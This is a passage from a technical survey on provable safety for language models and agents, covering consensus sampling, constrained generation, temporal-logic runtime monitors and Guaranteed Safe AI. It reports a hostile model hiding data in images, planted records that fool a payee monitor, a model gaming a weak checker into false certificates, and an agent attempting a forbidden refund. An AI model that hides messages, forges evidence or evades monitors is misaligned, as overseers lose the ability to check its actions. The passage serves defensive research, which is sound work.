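Suppose that two of three models are safe and the third is hostile. The hostile model always writes the same harmful text, which each safe model writes with probability 10⁻⁶. The software accepts this text about three times in a million. It accepts an ordinary answer 60% of the time if the safe models give that answer probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03 and the hostile model gives it 0.

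The proof of safety is short. In any one round, the system returns y if it drafts y and then accepts it. The probability of drafting y is the average of all k probabilities, which cancels the denominator above and leaves the average of the s smallest. That is no more than the average over any s models, including the safest s. Adding up over all the texts in the unsafe set U, and over at most R rounds, gives

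risk of the system ≤ R · (average risk of the safest s models)

The proof doesn't depend on what U contains, so the bound holds for every unsafe set and every prompt. The factor R is the same for answers of any length, whereas the factor in VALID's bound grows exponentially with length.

If the two safe models each have a risk of 10⁻⁶ on some prompt and R is 10, the system's risk is at most 10⁻⁵, whatever the hostile model does. If every prompt carried that risk, the health chatbot could still give about 3,200 unsafe answers a year. To meet the yearly target with R = 10, the safe models would need an average risk of 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

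### Risk against abstention

Let Z be the probability that a single round returns an answer. It equals the sum, over all possible texts, of the average of the s smallest probabilities, so it measures how much the models agree. All R rounds fail with probability

abstention rate = (1 − Z)ᴿ

A larger R makes abstention rarer but loosens the limit on risk. The table assumes that the safe models have a risk of 10⁻⁶.

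| Maximum drafts, R | Limit on risk | Abstention if Z = 0.3 | Abstention if Z = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 70% | 99% |
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 3% | 90% |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | almost never | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ | almost never | 0.004% |

These limits are pessimistic when the models agree well. The exact factor is (1 − (1 − Z)ᴿ)/Z, which never exceeds 1/Z, so with Z = 0.3 the risk stays below 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ even if the software keeps drafting forever. The cap on drafts matters because Z may be tiny on some prompts, and the operator usually doesn't know which. If Z were 10⁻⁵⁰, there would be no useful limit on the risk without the cap. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the same models can abstain less often without a looser worst-case limit on risk.

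When most of the models are safe, their agreement with each other is enough to limit how often the system abstains. If two of three models are safe and their overlap (the smaller of their two probabilities, summed over all texts) is 0.2, then Z is at least 0.1 whatever the third model does. The system then abstains at most 35% of the time with R = 10, and guaranteeing a rate below 1% takes R = 44. Without a safe majority, the limit on risk still holds for a correctly chosen s, but the hostile models can make the system abstain on every request.

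The method also discards good answers that only one model would have given. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because the model with the uniquely good answer could be the hostile one. They give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the American standards agency NIST adopted. Years later it turned out that the National Security Agency had planted a backdoor in it.

### Harms that inspection can't find

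A picture of a cat can carry a hidden message (steganography), and a working program can contain a planted security flaw. Cryptographic proofs show that no efficient classifier can detect some of these outputs. Consensus sampling can still limit them because it compares the probabilities that several models assign to an output, rather than inspecting the output for signs of harm. To send a particular message, a hostile model must assign higher probability to pictures that carry it, while the other models' probabilities for those pictures stay low.

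In a November 2025 talk on his work with colleagues, Adam Kalai explained that the method suits harms that honest models rarely produce. If attackers can get harmful output from even the better models 5% of the time, a limit of ten times that risk is 50%, which is useless. But an honest model should almost never hide a given secret message in a picture, so ten times its risk is still tiny. Accidental bugs in code are more like the first case, because honest models write them too.

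The same argument limits how much information a hostile model can smuggle out. Kalai and colleagues show that the model has no more influence than someone who looks at R drafts from the safe models and picks one or none. That person has R + 1 options, so the choice reveals at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 3.5 bits when R is 10.

They tested this with Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images, on 30 prompts such as "a horse running through a meadow". Two of the three sources were the ordinary model. The third used the same model to hide an invented 20-digit credit card number in each image, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 doctored images. Choosing a source at random would return a doctored image a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 returned none. It abstained 37% of the time with one draft, 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four.

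Thirty clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%, so the theorem is much stronger evidence than the test. The ordinary model would produce an image containing that particular hidden number by chance only about once in 2⁶⁷ images. The test was also easy, because the two honest sources were the same model and so overlapped completely, and the hostile source put all its probability on a single image. Kalai and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check.

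The guarantee covers one answer at a time. The card number contains about 67 bits, so at 3.5 bits per image the bound doesn't prevent a hostile model from leaking all of it over 20 images.

The reported probabilities must also be the ones that produced the draft. A dishonest provider could send a doctored image with the probability that an ordinary model would give it, and the software would accept the image. The operator can prevent this by drawing each token from the reported probabilities instead of letting the provider draw it.

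### Do real models agree enough?

Two good models may word the same advice differently, and these small differences multiply over a long answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that overlap can shrink exponentially with length, even between models trained in the same way. Overlap is much higher for short, constrained answers. For a yes-or-no question, it measures how much the models agree on the answer.

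Narang, Tajdini and colleagues reported both effects in *Defense via Consensus* (2026). They trained four copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to classify requests to a voice assistant and to answer medical questions. One copy learned from bad medical advice and the other three from good advice. The software could try up to 20 drafts.

| Assumed safe models, s | Classifications returned | Medical answers returned | Bad medical answers |
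|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 326 of 360 | 2 of 80 | 0 |
| 3 | 360 of 360 | 78 of 80 | 1 |

With s = 1, a draft needs support from every copy, including the badly trained one, and almost no medical answer had that support. The problem went away when three models were assumed to be safe, but only because that assumption was true. The good copies learned from identical data and differed only in their random seeds, so their answers probably overlapped more than those of three separate products would.

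The theorem guaranteed very little here. On their own, the three good copies gave bad advice in about 4% of their answers, and the theorem's bound is 20 times that, or more than 80%. The low failure rate is an experimental result, and a different hostile model might have done more damage.

Narang and colleagues prefer to check for agreement at every token. Their most cautious rule starts from the original model and keeps only the changes that all the trained copies share. It answered every medical question and gave 3 or 4 bad answers out of 80, whether one, two or three of the four copies were bad. This rule has no bound like the one for consensus sampling, and it depends on the original model, which gave only one bad answer in 80. A looser rule that required support from any three copies gave 36 bad answers out of 80 when three were bad. Consensus sampling has the same weakness if the operator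 sets s too high.

The operator also needs the models' probabilities, which can be hard to get, as with BEAVER. The GPT-3.5 service that Narang and colleagues used lists only the five most likely tokens at each step, so the operator can't compute the probability of a draft that contains any other token. This probability is even harder to compute for models that reason before answering, because the operator has to average over their chains of reasoning.

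Agreement is also weak evidence of safety if the models make the same mistakes. In the multiple-choice tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so using better models may not remove the problem. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and the Claude models it was compared with all failed on 6 of 46 difficult science questions, though the sample was small and exploratory.

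Models can all agree and still often be wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of four models from different families. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 76.9% on GPQA, a set of science questions, and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions.

These studies measured wrong answers rather than deliberate harm, but wrong answers include harmful errors such as a wrong dose. The theorem doesn't require the models to fail independently, only that s of them be safe on the prompt. If all three chatbots learned the same outdated dose, none of them is safe on that prompt. Consensus sampling therefore offers more protection against a flaw planted in one developer's model than against an attack or a medical error that affects all the models.

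### Answering every time

A health service that abstains on most questions isn't much use. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. It begins the same way but keeps the rejected drafts. After R rejections, it takes the drafts with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to s of them. For each one, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models gave that draft, then returns the draft with the highest total.

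The limit on risk gains a second term:

risk ≤ R · (average risk of the safest s models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ · ρ

where ρ is the probability that this last step returns an unsafe draft. Cui and colleagues argue that the new term becomes negligible as R grows. That is true only if R is much larger than 1/Z. With R = 10 and Z = 0.01, the system reaches the last step 90% of the time. If ρ were 10%, the limit on risk would be about 9%, compared with 10⁻⁵ for a system that abstains.

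In the extreme case, R = 1, the system has only one draft to choose from and returns whatever the first model wrote. If one of three models is hostile, the system returns that model's text a third of the time.

For its experiments, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* simulated hostile models by altering probability distributions taken from real models. It measured the "safe rate", the share of requests that ended with a text from a safe model. The share that ended with a text from an unsafe model is 100% minus the safe rate and the share of abstentions.

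| Outcome | Consensus sampling | Reliable version | Consensus sampling, colluding models | Reliable version, colluding models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from a safe model | 20% | 83% | 1% | 68% |
| Text from an unsafe model | 8% | 17% | 16% | 32% |
| Abstained | 72% | 0% | 83% | 0% |

The share of requests answered with an unsafe model's text roughly doubled in both settings, and the safe rate rose because the system stopped abstaining. Cui and colleagues nonetheless present the first row as a large gain in safety. A text from an unsafe model may be harmless, so none of these figures is a rate of harm. The change to the method makes sense for a service where giving no answer is worse than giving a doubtful one. If the health chatbot can send users to a pharmacist when it abstains, the original method is safer.

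Cui and colleagues also add a feedback step. When somebody later finds that an answer was unsafe, the software identifies the model that gave it the highest probability and leaves that model out of similar tasks. In simulations, about 90% of the models it identified were unsafe. This step requires a judge again, so it can't help with a hidden message that nobody discovers.

### Drawing only answers that pass an exact check

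Some requirements are simple enough for a program to check without error. The health service might require every answer about ibuprofen to contain a fixed sentence warning people with stomach ulcers. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, ask how to guarantee that a model follows such a rule while changing its behaviour as little as possible.

Let a(y) be the model's probability for answer y, and let A be the total probability of the answers that pass the check. The ideal distribution is

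g(y) = a(y)/A if y passes, and 0 otherwise

Conditioning a model on a hard constraint removes the answers that violate it and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Of all the distributions that always satisfy the constraint, the result has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model.

Training alone can't enforce a hard rule, such as never using the word "bad". A model trained on examples without that word will use it less often, but standard training never lowers a token's probability to exactly zero. The operator could instead block the word at every step and rescale the remaining probabilities, which enforces the rule but distorts the distribution. Suppose a model begins with "not" or "very", half the time each. After "not" it writes "bad" 90% of the time and "good" 10%, and after "very" it does the reverse. Blocking "bad" makes "not good" and "very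 good" equally common, but "very good" should make up 90% of answers, because the original model writes it nine times as often as "not good".

To match the ideal distribution, a token-by-token model would have to compute at each step what share of the possible continuations will pass. Kim and colleagues prove that this is sometimes infeasible. Suppose a model writes a difficult puzzle followed by a guess at its solution, and a check accepts only correct solutions. The ideal distribution then includes only puzzles that have a solution. If an efficient token-by-token model had exactly this distribution, we could tell whether a puzzle can be solved by checking whether the model gives it any probability. For some kinds of puzzle, no efficient method can decide this, assuming P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The theorem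 covers the worst case, and for some simple rules a model can match the ideal distribution exactly.

Rejection sampling avoids the difficulty by drawing complete answers from the original model until one passes. The returned answers follow the ideal distribution exactly. This takes 1/A drafts on average, which is a small number if the model usually obeys the rule and a large one if it rarely does.

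GUARD reduces the cost by first training a second model, a′, to imitate the ideal distribution, and then applying rejection sampling to that. Every answer still passes the check, but the distribution is no longer exactly right. Kim and colleagues prove that

divergence of a′ from the ideal = divergence of GUARD's output from the ideal + log(1/acceptance rate)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so training a′ to be closer to the ideal tightens the limit on both the distortion and the number of wasted drafts.

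In one experiment, Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens of text containing "amazing". Training raised the share of drafts that met this constraint from 0.23% to 41.6%, which cut the number of drafts needed, on average, from about 435 to two or three. In another, a version of GPT-2 had to write a happy ending for a story with a sad opening, and the share of drafts that met the constraint rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

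Asking the model to include "amazing" also raised the acceptance rate, but it changed the texts much more. They were more alike, and the word tended to appear near the beginning. The best results came from using such a prompt to start the training.

The happy-ending guarantee has a specification gap that the "amazing" guarantee doesn't, because an ending counted as happy if a classifier gave it a positivity score above 0.98. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

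Rejection can make other harms more common. Removing the failing answers multiplies the probability of every remaining answer by 1/A, including unsafe answers that the check doesn't detect. If 60% of the chatbot's drafts contain the ulcer warning, a wrong dose can become at most 1.7 times as likely. If only 0.23% of drafts passed, the factor could be as high as 435. An operator should therefore be suspicious of a rule that the model rarely satisfies, and set a maximum number of drafts in case no answer to some prompt can pass.

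### Matching the method to the harm

GUARD suits the ulcer warning because a pharmacist can write the rule down and nobody has to trust the model to follow it. It also handles warnings that come late in an answer, because it checks only complete texts. It can't help with a hidden message because no reliable check for one exists. Consensus sampling can help with hidden messages if enough of the models are safe and their outputs overlap. Neither method deals well with the slowly damaging diet plan, because no program can recognise it and several chatbots may have learned it from the same websites.

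An operator can also combine the two by rejecting any draft that fails the exact check before comparing the models' probabilities. This can only lower the chance that a round returns a given text, so the limit of R times the average risk of the safest s models still holds. Every answer also satisfies the rule, but the system abstains more often.

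## Specifying behaviour over sequences of actions

An AI agent, a model that can use tools such as databases and payment systems, can do harm through a series of steps that are each harmless on their own. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that helps plan medical evacuations in a war. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo manifest and sends the aircraft across. The rules allow each of these tool calls on its own. But the free text of the new manifest mentions ammunition, so the last call sends ammunition across the line under a medical emblem. A judge that looks at one call at a time would probably find nothing to flag.

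Temporal logic is a language for rules about order and time, and each rule is true or false of a whole trace. A standard example is "no data access before authentication". Under this rule, a customer-service agent can open an order only after confirming who is asking. The rule applies to each trace separately, whereas a Lumos specification sets a minimum probability over a population of prompts. The rule also refers only to recorded events and does not estimate future danger, as the latent-state guardrail of Pandya and colleagues does.

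### Writing a rule as a formula

The health chatbot's rule was that it states a dose only after the interaction checker has returned a result. Let checked(d) mean that the checker has returned a result for drug d, and let dose(d) mean that the chatbot states a dose of d. The rule is then

□ ∀d ( dose(d) → ◆ checked(d) )

The square means "at every point in the trace", ∀d means "for every drug d", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond means "at some earlier point". Here are two short traces for a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner.

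| Step | First trace | Second trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User reports warfarin | User reports warfarin |
| 2 | checked(ibuprofen) | checked(paracetamol) |
| 3 | dose(ibuprofen) | dose(ibuprofen) |

Steps 1 and 2 can't break the rule in either trace, because the chatbot states no dose there. At step 3 it states a dose of ibuprofen, so the rule requires an earlier checked(ibuprofen). The first trace has one and satisfies the rule. The second has only checked(paracetamol) and breaks it. Without the variable d, the rule would only require a check of some drug before any dose is stated, and the second trace would satisfy it.

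The first trace is still dangerous. Ibuprofen and warfarin together can cause serious bleeding, and a good checker would have reported this at step 2. The chatbot stated the dose anyway, and the rule allows that because it requires a result but not a favourable one. The operator can fix this by replacing checked(d) with cleared(d), which is true only if the checker found no serious interaction. There is another gap if the user mentions a new medicine after the check. Temporal logic has an operator called "since" for such cases:

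□ ∀d ( dose(d) → (¬newmedicine since cleared(d)) )

Now the chatbot may state a dose only if the checker has cleared the drug and the user has reported no new medicine since then.

Some temporal logics can also express limits on elapsed time. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that lets an agent export data only if the user's consent is less than 24 hours old. In the paper's test log, an export passed the check 12 hours after consent, and the same export failed it at 48 hours.

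All of these rules are prefix-closed, since no later event can undo a dose that came too early. Software can therefore check whether an action breaks them when the action occurs. Rules about the future are harder to check, such as one that requires the chatbot to give the emergency number after a user reports chest pain. As with the late ulcer warning, software cannot confirm a violation until the conversation ends.

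### Checking each action before it happens

To enforce a rule, the operator needs software that records the agent's actions. It should sit between the model and its tools, so that the trace contains what the agent did and not what it reported. The software translates each proposed call into the terms of the formula, adds it to the trace and checks whether the longer trace would break the rule. If it would, the software can refuse the call, ask the model for another one or hand the case to a person.

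The translation can also introduce errors. One call can make several facts true at the same moment, for example by moving a record and opening a channel to another hospital. If the software gives each fact a separate time step, the time limits in the rules gradually become inaccurate without anyone noticing.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called Agent-C. Developers write rules with terms such as Before, After and Forall. Under one rule for an online shop, the agent may open an order only if it has already looked up the user by email, the lookup succeeded, and the order exists and belongs to that user.

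Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of formulas true. It allows a call only if the solver finds that the trace could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule. If the solver runs out of time, Agent-C discards the call, so a timeout can block a useful action but can't let a forbidden one through. To retry after a rejection, Agent-C can return to the start of the call and draw different tokens if the model is open. With commercial services that hide the token probabilities, it must resend the whole prompt.

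Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. For rules about the future, this means only that compliance is still possible. If the agent opens a file and never closes it, Agent-C ends the session with an error mark. The guarantee of full compliance covers only sessions that end without an error mark.

Agent-C also checks tool calls but not ordinary text, so it would not check doses that the health chatbot states in sentences. The operator could make the chatbot send every dose through a tool that inserts the number into the answer. A filter would then have to catch any dose written without the tool, and that filter is a judge that can miss some.

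### How Agent-C performed

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays a customer. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. They added 17 tasks to each group, all with a customer who wants something the company's policy forbids. The table shows the results for the shop, first without Agent-C and then with it.

| Model | Followed the policy in ordinary tasks | Finished ordinary tasks within the policy | Caused harm in forbidden tasks |
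|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% | 14% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% | 29% → 0% |
| GPT-5 | 92% → 100% | 71% → 74% | 4% → 0% |

Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to the wrong payment account, although its instructions prohibited this. With DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a language model as the judge, Qwen3-32B caused harm in 20% of the forbidden shop tasks, about one task more than without any guardrail.

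Agent-C blocks every call that breaks the encoded policy, so the 100% figures mainly confirm that the software works as the theorem predicts. The harm rates of zero are slightly more informative, because the researchers listed the harmful actions for each task by hand. But observing no harm in 17 tasks is compatible with a true harm rate of up to 20% (Clopper-Pearson), so the theorem is the stronger evidence here too.

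The agents also finished more tasks with Agent-C, partly because the scoring counted a task as a failure if the agent broke the policy to finish it. Even with Agent-C, they finished only 35% to 44% of the airline tasks. Across both settings, Agent-C raised the average time for ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

Blocking doesn't always work so well. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of such methods, including another that used τ-bench. In that study, the monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". The results of the two τ-bench studies may differ because an agent keeps trying after a refusal, so a monitor that misses 6% of unsafe actions gives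 it many chances to get one through. The studies may also differ in other ways that matter, such as their models and policies.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues studied only detection. They replayed recorded runs from existing benchmarks through MonPoly, an established program for checking temporal rules. AgentDojo contains runs in which an agent encounters instructions that an attacker planted in its data. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look ordinary until a harmful last step.

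They wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out or changing a device's settings. They also wrote two more specific rules for AgentDojo. The agent may pay only people already in the account's records and email only people already in the user's directory. The AgentDojo figures below are for GPT-4o.

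| Rule | Recorded runs | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five general rules | STAC | 71.8% | no harmless runs |
| Five general rules | AgentDojo | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Approval before any payment | AgentDojo, banking | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Known payee | AgentDojo, banking | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Approval before sending data | AgentDojo, office work | 42.5% | 15.2% |
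| Known recipient | AgentDojo, office work | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The general rules hardly tested temporal logic. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, so none of the 6,899 runs contains an approval. The rules therefore flagged every action that looked risky, and Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of keywords would have given the same results. Many false alarms were inevitable because people do ask agents to make payments and send email. If the rules flagged the same share of the health chatbot's requests, they would flag about 253,000 harmless ones a day.

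The two specific rules do depend on history. The same payment can pass in one run and fail in another, depending on whether the payee was already in the records. GPT-4o had only 25 harmless banking runs, so the drop from 44% to 24% is a drop from 11 runs to 6. Across all the models in AgentDojo, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless banking runs. It couldn't have added any, because it flags only payments that the general rule also flags.

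A warning also has to come early enough to prevent harm. On AgentDojo, the general rules fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, and only at that call in another 17.7%. On STAC, they fired before the final call in 11.8% of the chains, because the harm is concentrated in the last step. Both results come from replays, so they don't show what an agent would have done after a refusal.

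A third collection, R-Judge, contains many cases where the harm is in the text itself, such as misinformation or unsafe advice, so rules about tool calls can't detect it. The general rules flagged 23.6% of its unsafe records and 16.3% of its safe ones.

### What a satisfied formula leaves open

A monitor can check exactly and reliably whether a given trace satisfies a given formula. Kekatos and colleagues ran four monitors on the STAC data, including one with a machine-verified core, and all four flagged the same 347 chains. The uncertainty comes from how the trace and the formula were made.

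The trace must contain every relevant action. If an agent can send email through a general command line as well as its email tool, a rule about the email tool doesn't cover emails sent from the command line. Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the data behind the tools. If a pharmacist at a health service added a medicine to a patient's record just after the interaction check, the trace would still satisfy the rule requiring that check.

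The software must also translate each action into the right term. Kekatos and colleagues did this by looking for keywords in tool names, and their method matched hand labels for 47 of 54 names. An early version treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, so it wrongly matched the names of Slack tools. With the same formulas but four different mappings, the detection rate on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and the false alarm rate from 26.0% to 43.9%.

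An attacker may also be able to write in the trace. The payee rule depends on a list of known payees, which the monitor compiled from text the agent had read. Kekatos and colleagues added one line in the format of a genuine record to each of the 403 banking runs the rule had flagged. The monitor then accepted the attacker's account as a known payee in 94% of them. For email recipients, the figure was 99% of 203 runs.

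They fixed this by accepting a name only from the reply to a lookup that the agent had actually made. After that, the planted lines never worked. Detection and false alarms on the original recordings stayed exactly the same, so a tester who never tried to fool the monitor would have had no reason to prefer the safer version of the rule. The fix doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup.

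Finally, someone has to write the correct rule, and the first warfarin trace shows how a sensible sentence can become an inadequate formula. Language models can help write rules, but the evidence on how well they do so is mixed. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the shop's rules from the policy document, and an agent using these rules scored the same on 115 tasks as one using the handwritten rules. But the generated rules contained extra checks, so the equal scores don't show that the two sets are equivalent.

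### Evidence that comes from the model itself

A checker can apply the right rule and still be wrong if it relies on facts the model supplies. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) measured how often this happens. Vyas and Stoev asked language models for designs in five fields, including electrical filters and drug-carrying particles, and used ordinary code to check each design against physical equations. The whole system can certify a design, declare the goal impossible or answer "unknown".

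One goal was to verify that two orbiting bodies of 36 and 29 solar masses had a chirp mass of 50 solar masses. Chirp mass is calculated from the masses of the two bodies, and the correct value here is 28.1, so the system should have refused. In the weak version of the check, the model submitted both the masses and the claimed result, so it could substitute a pair whose chirp mass really is 50 and get a certificate for the wrong pair. In the strong version, the code took the masses from the goal, which the model couldn't change, and calculated the chirp mass itself.

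Gemini 2.5 Flash was run five times on each of three goals of this kind in each of three conditions. With the weak check, it obtained a false certificate in 10 of 15 trials at temperature 0 and in 6 of 15 at temperature 1. With an old software bug deliberately restored, it obtained 3 in 15, bringing the total to 19 in 45. The strong check issued no false certificates in 45 trials on the same goals, and none in a partly overlapping set of 80 trials that covered all five fields and two models.

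On the full set of 25 impossible goals, the weak check gave Gemini two false certificates. Without a checker, but with a prompt that allowed it to answer "impossible", Gemini also produced two false designs. The numbers are small, but they provide no evidence that the weak check was better than letting the model refuse.

Vyas and Stoev argue that the strong check can't be forged because the model cannot write the certified value, and they treat the trials as a test of their software. By themselves, 80 trials without a forgery are compatible with a forgery rate of up to 4.5%. The argument is sound as long as the software reads the fixed values correctly from the goal. But it covers only the equations, and a drug particle can satisfy the equations for stability and still fail in the laboratory because of forces the equations leave out.

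The system was still useful under the strict separation. With the engine checking its proposals, Gemini reached a certified design for 44 of 50 achievable goals, compared with 26 valid designs on its own. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, obtained no false certificates on the impossible goals even with the weak check, but only because it never completed the procedure.

Rules on traces can have the same weakness. For policies that require the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records an approval in the trace. If nothing else checks the approval, a model could record one that the customer never gave, and the trace would still satisfy the rule. A button that only the customer can press would prevent this. Similarly, the interaction checker should get the list of a user's medicines directly from the patient's record, not from the health chatbot. If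 the chatbot supplied the list and left out warfarin, the checker would clear ibuprofen, and every formula above would be satisfied.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A rule on traces limits what the chatbot does, but people care about what happens to the patient. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* attempts to extend guarantees to such outcomes. Its verifier uses a world model to check the system's effects against the specification, and may produce either a proof that violations never happen or a reliable upper limit on their probability. The world model must include every future effect that matters to the specification, and should overstate the dangers where possible.

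The paper ranks possible versions of each part. Specifications range from the intuitions of human raters, through handwritten rules for limited properties, to a complete account of what people want. Verifiers range from ad hoc tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. World models range from none, through opaque simulators and models that experts have audited, to models proven to follow from the laws of physics. The paper ranks specifications that hold in every possible world highest, because they need no world model. The ibuprofen rule comes close to this, but only because it doesn't take the patient into account.

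One of the paper's examples is a system for diagnosis and medical advice. Its specification is to diagnose precisely and recommend effective treatment, and its world model describes the human body and the environmental causes of disease. The paper describes both briefly, without formulas.

A footnote gives a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least

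(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. If each of the health chatbot's answers is one step, meeting the yearly target requires the model of the human body to be wrong for at most about one answer in 300 million.

### Can anyone build the world model?

Critics doubt that formal guarantees can cover effects in the physical world. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that some proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't know what much of human RNA does. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by proponents, quotes a critic who points to the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a formal guarantee for its onboard software, but the guarantee didn't cover the physical landing or even a short circuit in the computer.

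The reply accepts that a proof about a model isn't a proof about the world, but argues that the model only has to be accurate, not exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature is 20 or 45. A model can likewise leave open what a person will do, as long as the proof covers every possibility. Simple models can also work surprisingly well. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber, and the robot could beat most humans. But nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error, so the robot is evidence that simple models are useful, but not that they can support a guarantee.

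The proponents also suggest using software to compare real observations with the model's predictions and switch to a simpler, more cautious system if the two don't match. Operators can verify the system for one short period at a time and shut it down if the proof for the next period isn't ready. The proponents argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down.

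A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the hope for useful approximations of this kind "risible" and adds that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second point seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring tests whether it is.

The first point is harder to answer for medicine. A conservative model of patients has to include people with undiagnosed ulcers and rare allergies. Almost any drug can harm somebody in such a model, so the verifier would reject nearly all advice. A limit on the probability of harm would allow for rare reactions, but it would require knowing how rare they are. Monitoring also helps a chatbot less than it helps a car, which can brake when its sensor readings don't match the model, because a chatbot can't take back advice that a user has already followed.

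### Defining harm

Even with a perfect world model, the verifier would need a formal definition of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* uses a ban on harmful advice from a chatbot as an example of a specification that is hard to write. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice the AI *believes* is harmful would require a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may stop tracking harm once a powerful system optimises that measure.

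The paper argues that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so this difficulty isn't specific to its own approach. That is fair, but it doesn't make the specification easier to write. The paper also expects better AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two proposed specifications differ.

A more convincing reply is that some valuable properties are easy to specify. The paper's examples include a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. This approach certifies something narrower than the absence of all harm, as an operator does when choosing a harm that experts can label. Some critics agree with the approach. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes formally verified software, though not as a substitute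 for other work on AI safety. Another commenter on the proponents' reply thinks the plan to secure existing software is worth keeping.

### Progress in small worlds

The successes of 2025 and 2026 have come where somebody could write down a model of the relevant world. Vyas and Stoev's system has all three parts on a small scale, with physical equations as the world model, the user's goal as the specification and ordinary code as the verifier. In the evacuation study by Kekatos and colleagues, the world model is a map of places and data stores, and a monitor tries each proposed action on a copy of this model before allowing it. In simulation, a planner that wasn't given the rules reached a forbidden state in most missions without this check and in none with it. About four in five of the missions in which the monitor refused an action still ended acceptably. The protection failed when the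 monitor couldn't observe all the tools or when somebody could forge the evidence.

The larger programme needs a method that is sound, complete and scalable, and that preserves the meaning of the requirements and the usefulness of the agent. Dantas and colleagues searched the literature in May 2026 and found none with all of these properties. They describe runtime monitoring as the most mature approach, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short periods. They also rate the evidence for seven of their nine main conclusions as very uncertain, because each depends on only one or two studies in narrow fields.

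The health chatbot's closest equivalent to a small world is a pharmacist's table of maximum doses and interactions. If every dose has to pass through a tool that checks this table, software can prove that no dose exceeds the limit for the age and weight in the patient's record. The proof wouldn't cover a mistake in the table, an unrecorded ulcer or a patient who takes twice the stated amount.

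## Checking a published safety claim

Most operators will find a safety guarantee on a product page or in a paper's abstract, rather than prove one themselves, and have to work out how much it covers. The steps below apply however the guarantee is formalized.

1. Find the theorem or the count behind the claim. Product pages seldom include either, so look for a technical paper or the documentation. For a theorem, write down the inequality and its assumptions. For a count, write down the numerator and the denominator.
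2. Fill in the choices that every guarantee makes. Who or what labels an output unsafe? Which prompts does the result cover? Does it limit the probability of one text or of the whole unsafe set, and is the unit an answer, a conversation or a trace? How confident is the result, and what has to stay the same after the test? If the publisher leaves a question open, assume the least favourable answer.
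3. Compare the result with the headline, word by word.
4. Restate the claim at the strength that the evidence supports, and convert it to another form only if the conversion is valid.

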